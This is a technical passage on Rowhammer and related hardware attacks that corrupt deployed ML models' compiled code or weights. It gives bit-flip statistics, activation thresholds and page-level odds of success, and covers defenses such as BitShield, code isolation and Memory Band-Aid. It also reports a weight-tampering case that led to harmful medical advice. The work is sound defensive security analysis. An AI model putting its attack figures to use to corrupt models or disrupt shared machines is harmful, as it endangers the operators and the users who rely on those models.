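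Some operators compile a model into a standalone program that contains both the weights and the code, instead of running it in a framework like PyTorch. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues flipped every bit in the code of 13 such programs, one at a time, and measured the model's accuracy after each flip. On average, flipping any one of 2.88% of the bits reduced the model to random guessing, and each program had at least 11,588 such bits.

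These are the results for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The quantized versions store their weights in a format with fewer bits:

| Model | Bits of code | Harmful bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 343,248 | 12,070 | 3.52% |
| ResNet50, quantized | 728,712 | 15,846 | 2.17% |
| GoogLeNet | 972,440 | 28,926 | 2.97% |
| GoogLeNet, quantized | 1,384,904 | 11,588 | 0.84% |
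| DenseNet121 | 1,451,256 | 40,514 | 2.79% |
| DenseNet121, quantized | 2,666,280 | 13,944 | 0.52% |

In Chen and colleagues' figures, the share of harmful bits is 38 to 81% lower in the quantized programs than in the ordinary versions, though they see no notable difference between the two. Each quantized program still has thousands of harmful bits, and an attacker needs to flip only one of them.

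A single bit flip can do serious damage because it can turn one instruction into another. In one example, a flip turns a copy instruction into a return instruction, which ends the current function. The program then skips the rest of the layer's calculation and passes on whatever was already in the output buffer. If the buffer contains only zeros, the model gives the same answer for every image. On average, about 81% of the harmful flips made the model give one particular answer most of the time.

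The attacker would also have little trouble finding a suitable weak cell. Tol and colleagues' calculation uses 34 weak cells per page. With 2.88% of positions harmful, a page of code would then have about one weak cell on a harmful bit. Even if only half of the weak cells flip in the required direction, a page has about a 40% chance of having at least one usable cell. Flips elsewhere on the same page could crash the program, though.

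#### Putting code in the protected region

The code is tiny compared with the weights. ResNet50's code takes up about 42 KB, or 11 pages of 4 KB, so it would fit in almost any protected region.

Linux normally maps programs and libraries from the page cache, so tenants can share the page frames that hold code even if each has a private copy of the weights. An operator who has stopped sharing weight files therefore has to stop sharing code too, for example by giving each tenant a separate copy of the library files. Siloz prevents this sharing between virtual machines because each one's page cache lies in its own subarrays, as long as the host doesn't merge identical pages.

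#### BitShield

BitShield, developed by Chen and colleagues, checks a compiled model for damage while it runs, regardless of where the program lies in memory. An attacker could easily defeat an ordinary checksum by flipping a bit in the code that compares the checksums, so BitShield combines two kinds of check.

The first compares the code's checksum with the correct value before every layer. If they differ, the program deliberately crashes.

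The second looks for signs that the model is no longer reaching its answers in the usual way. It measures how far the output probabilities are from an even guess over all classes, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then calculates how strongly this distance depends on the weights of the last layer and adds up the absolute values of the results. Let G be this sum. Before deployment, BitShield records the smallest, average and largest G for the training images and sets two limits:

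lower limit = G_min − 0.3 × (G_avg − G_min)

upper limit = G_max + 0.3 × (G_max − G_avg)

For example, if the recorded values are 2, 5 and 9, the limits are 1.1 and 10.2. An input that produces a value outside this range raises an alarm.

To stop an attacker from disabling the second check, BitShield ties it to the code's checksum. The compiler scrambles some of the numbers the check needs, using the checksum of the undamaged code as the key. While the model runs, the program recalculates the checksum and uses it to unscramble the numbers. A flipped bit anywhere in the code gives the wrong key, so the numbers come out wrong and the check is likely to raise an alarm.

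In tests against attackers who knew the model and every detail of the defense, BitShield mitigated 97.51% of attacks on average and slowed the models by 2.47%. Chen and colleagues count detection as mitigation, so a mitigated attack can still interrupt the service. BitShield works only for compiled models, which excludes the common case of models running in PyTorch. For PyTorch models, isolating the code is the more general solution.

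### Crashes

Isolation limits where an attacker can flip bits, but they can still flip bits in their own memory. On a machine with ECC, these flips can cause errors that the memory controller can't correct. Linux can often respond by ending only the program that was using the damaged memory. If the processor can't recover, the whole machine stops, along with any model running on it, even if the model's weights are intact.

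Strict memory checks can make denial-of-service attacks worse. When Intel's SGX, which encrypts and checks a program's memory, detects a failed check, the processor locks up until someone restarts the machine. An attacker can trigger this by hammering their own protected memory. Fiedler and colleagues describe such systems as resistant to Rowhammer but with much lower availability.

The newer DDR5 protection that counts each row's activations has a similar weakness. When a count gets too high, the memory chip signals the controller to allow time to refresh the neighboring rows. An attacker can trigger these signals repeatedly, which slows the machine for other users. GPUs are even easier to disrupt, since one uncorrectable error stopped every program on the cards that GPUThor attacked.

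An attacker who only wants an outage can crash the machine, which is much easier than changing the model unnoticed. The operator can keep a second copy of the model on another physical machine and move suspicious tenants when corrected memory errors rise. The operator can also prevent the problem by keeping untrusted tenants off the machine.

### Limiting how fast an attacker can open rows

Memory Band-Aid prevents the hammering itself by limiting how much data an untrusted thread can read from each bank, so the thread can't open any row often enough to flip a bit. Weights and attackers can then share memory in any arrangement. The limit also prevents an attacker from causing crashes by hammering their own rows.

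The limit follows from the Rowhammer threshold, which ranges from 7,000 to 31,000 openings per aggressor row in the ten DDR4 modules that Fiedler and colleagues considered. Each access reads 64 bytes, so at 50 MiB per second a thread can make about 52,400 accesses to one bank in 64 milliseconds. A typical modern pattern spreads these accesses over nine rows, so each row is opened about 5,800 times, which is below the threshold of all ten modules.

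Fiedler and colleagues assume that target row refresh stops attacks with only two aggressor rows. Without that refresh, an attacker could open each of two rows about 26,000 times at the same speed. Keeping each row below 7,000 openings would require limiting the speed to about 13 MiB per second.

The limit of 50 MiB per second applies to each bank separately, so a thread that spreads its reads evenly can still reach 3.1 GiB per second on a machine with 64 banks and 12.5 GiB per second on one with 256. Only untrusted threads have a limit, so a trusted model server would run at full speed.

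#### What current processors can do

Current AMD processors and Intel's Xeon server processors can already limit a program's memory traffic, but only for all banks together. Fiedler and colleagues ran a loop that reads nine addresses in turn and counted how often it repeated in 64 milliseconds:

| Processor | Without a limit | With the tightest limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 7700X | 98,200 | 9,100 |
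| AMD Epyc 8024P | 129,800 | 8,300 |
| Intel Xeon 4514Y | 199,400 | 69,700 |
| Intel Xeon 4410T | 131,100 | 61,800 |

The AMD limits are tight enough to protect nine of the ten modules from this pattern. The Intel limits are far too loose.

The defense can slow programs severely today because it lacks separate limits for each bank. A secure setting slowed ordinary desktop programs by a factor of up to 4.3 and a deliberately demanding test by a factor of up to 349. Fiedler and colleagues estimate that separate limits would reduce the slowdown to between 0 and 9.4% for desktop programs and to a factor of at most 5.1 for the demanding test. Adding these limits would require changes to the processor's memory controller.

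#### Where the limit falls short

The limit applies to each thread separately, so several threads could hammer the same bank together and exceed the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues respond that nobody has done this successfully on a CPU. This response is less reassuring for GPUs, because GPUHammer depends on many threads working together.

On a shared machine, tenants do not trust each other, so their model servers would have limits too. A single thread reading at 3.1 GiB per second would take 4.8 seconds to read the example model's 14.9 GiB of weights once. Sixteen threads would take 0.3 seconds, but an attacker could also use 16 threads to access memory faster. A limit on each tenant's total rate would stop attackers from gaining speed by adding threads, but it would also slow tenants' models considerably.

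RowPress is outside the defense's scope because, according to Fiedler and colleagues, nobody has reproduced it on newer DDR4 modules. A limit on traffic wouldn't obviously stop it, since holding a row open requires few accesses. A limit on processor threads also wouldn't slow down a network card that accesses memory directly, as in Throwhammer. The security tests measured how often the loop could run but included no attempt to flip bits.

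Memory Band-Aid is most useful where an operator can't control placement, such as on a machine without a suitable allocator. It is also meant as a second layer of defense that an operator can adjust through a software update when a new attack appears.

### Tampering without Rowhammer

Memory placement does not stop an attacker who can write to the weights directly. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, showed that an attacker could alter a running model's weights in under a minute. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

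The attacker needs much more access than an ordinary co-tenant has. According to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), a "sufficiently privileged component" can change the weights after the usual checks. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that this access is easiest to gain through the host machine's own software.

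NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack. These protections make it harder, but GPUBreach and GPUThor both gained administrator rights on the host with the IOMMU on, so Rowhammer can provide the access this tampering requires.

### Defenses for each remaining attack

The following table also includes attacks from earlier sections that isolation stops only under certain conditions:

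| Attack | Defense that stops it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Double | Guard rows at least as wide as the blast radius | Memory with a larger blast radius than expected |
| Hammering through remapped rows | Guards based on physical row positions | Repaired rows that the operator doesn't know about |
| ColumnDisturb | An empty subarray on each side of the weights, or faster refresh | Newer chips in which bits flip sooner |
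| RowPress | Guard rows or separate subarrays | Defenses that count row openings may react too late |
| Flipping bits that the defender didn't list | Isolation of all the weights | Systems that can protect only selected rows |
| PTHammer | Separate regions for page tables | Allocators that leave page tables next to other data |
| Hammering through network buffers | Guard rows around the buffers, or a separate domain for them | Weights in the same domain as the buffers |
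| Flips in model code or libraries | Private copies of the code in a protected region | Libraries that tenants still share |
| Crashes from uncorrectable errors | No untrusted tenants on the machine | Outages on shared machines, which a second copy elsewhere can shorten |
| GPU page-table attacks | A whole card for each customer | Untrusted code that the customer runs on the card |
| Direct changes by privileged software | Protection of the host and its firmware | Placement has no effect |
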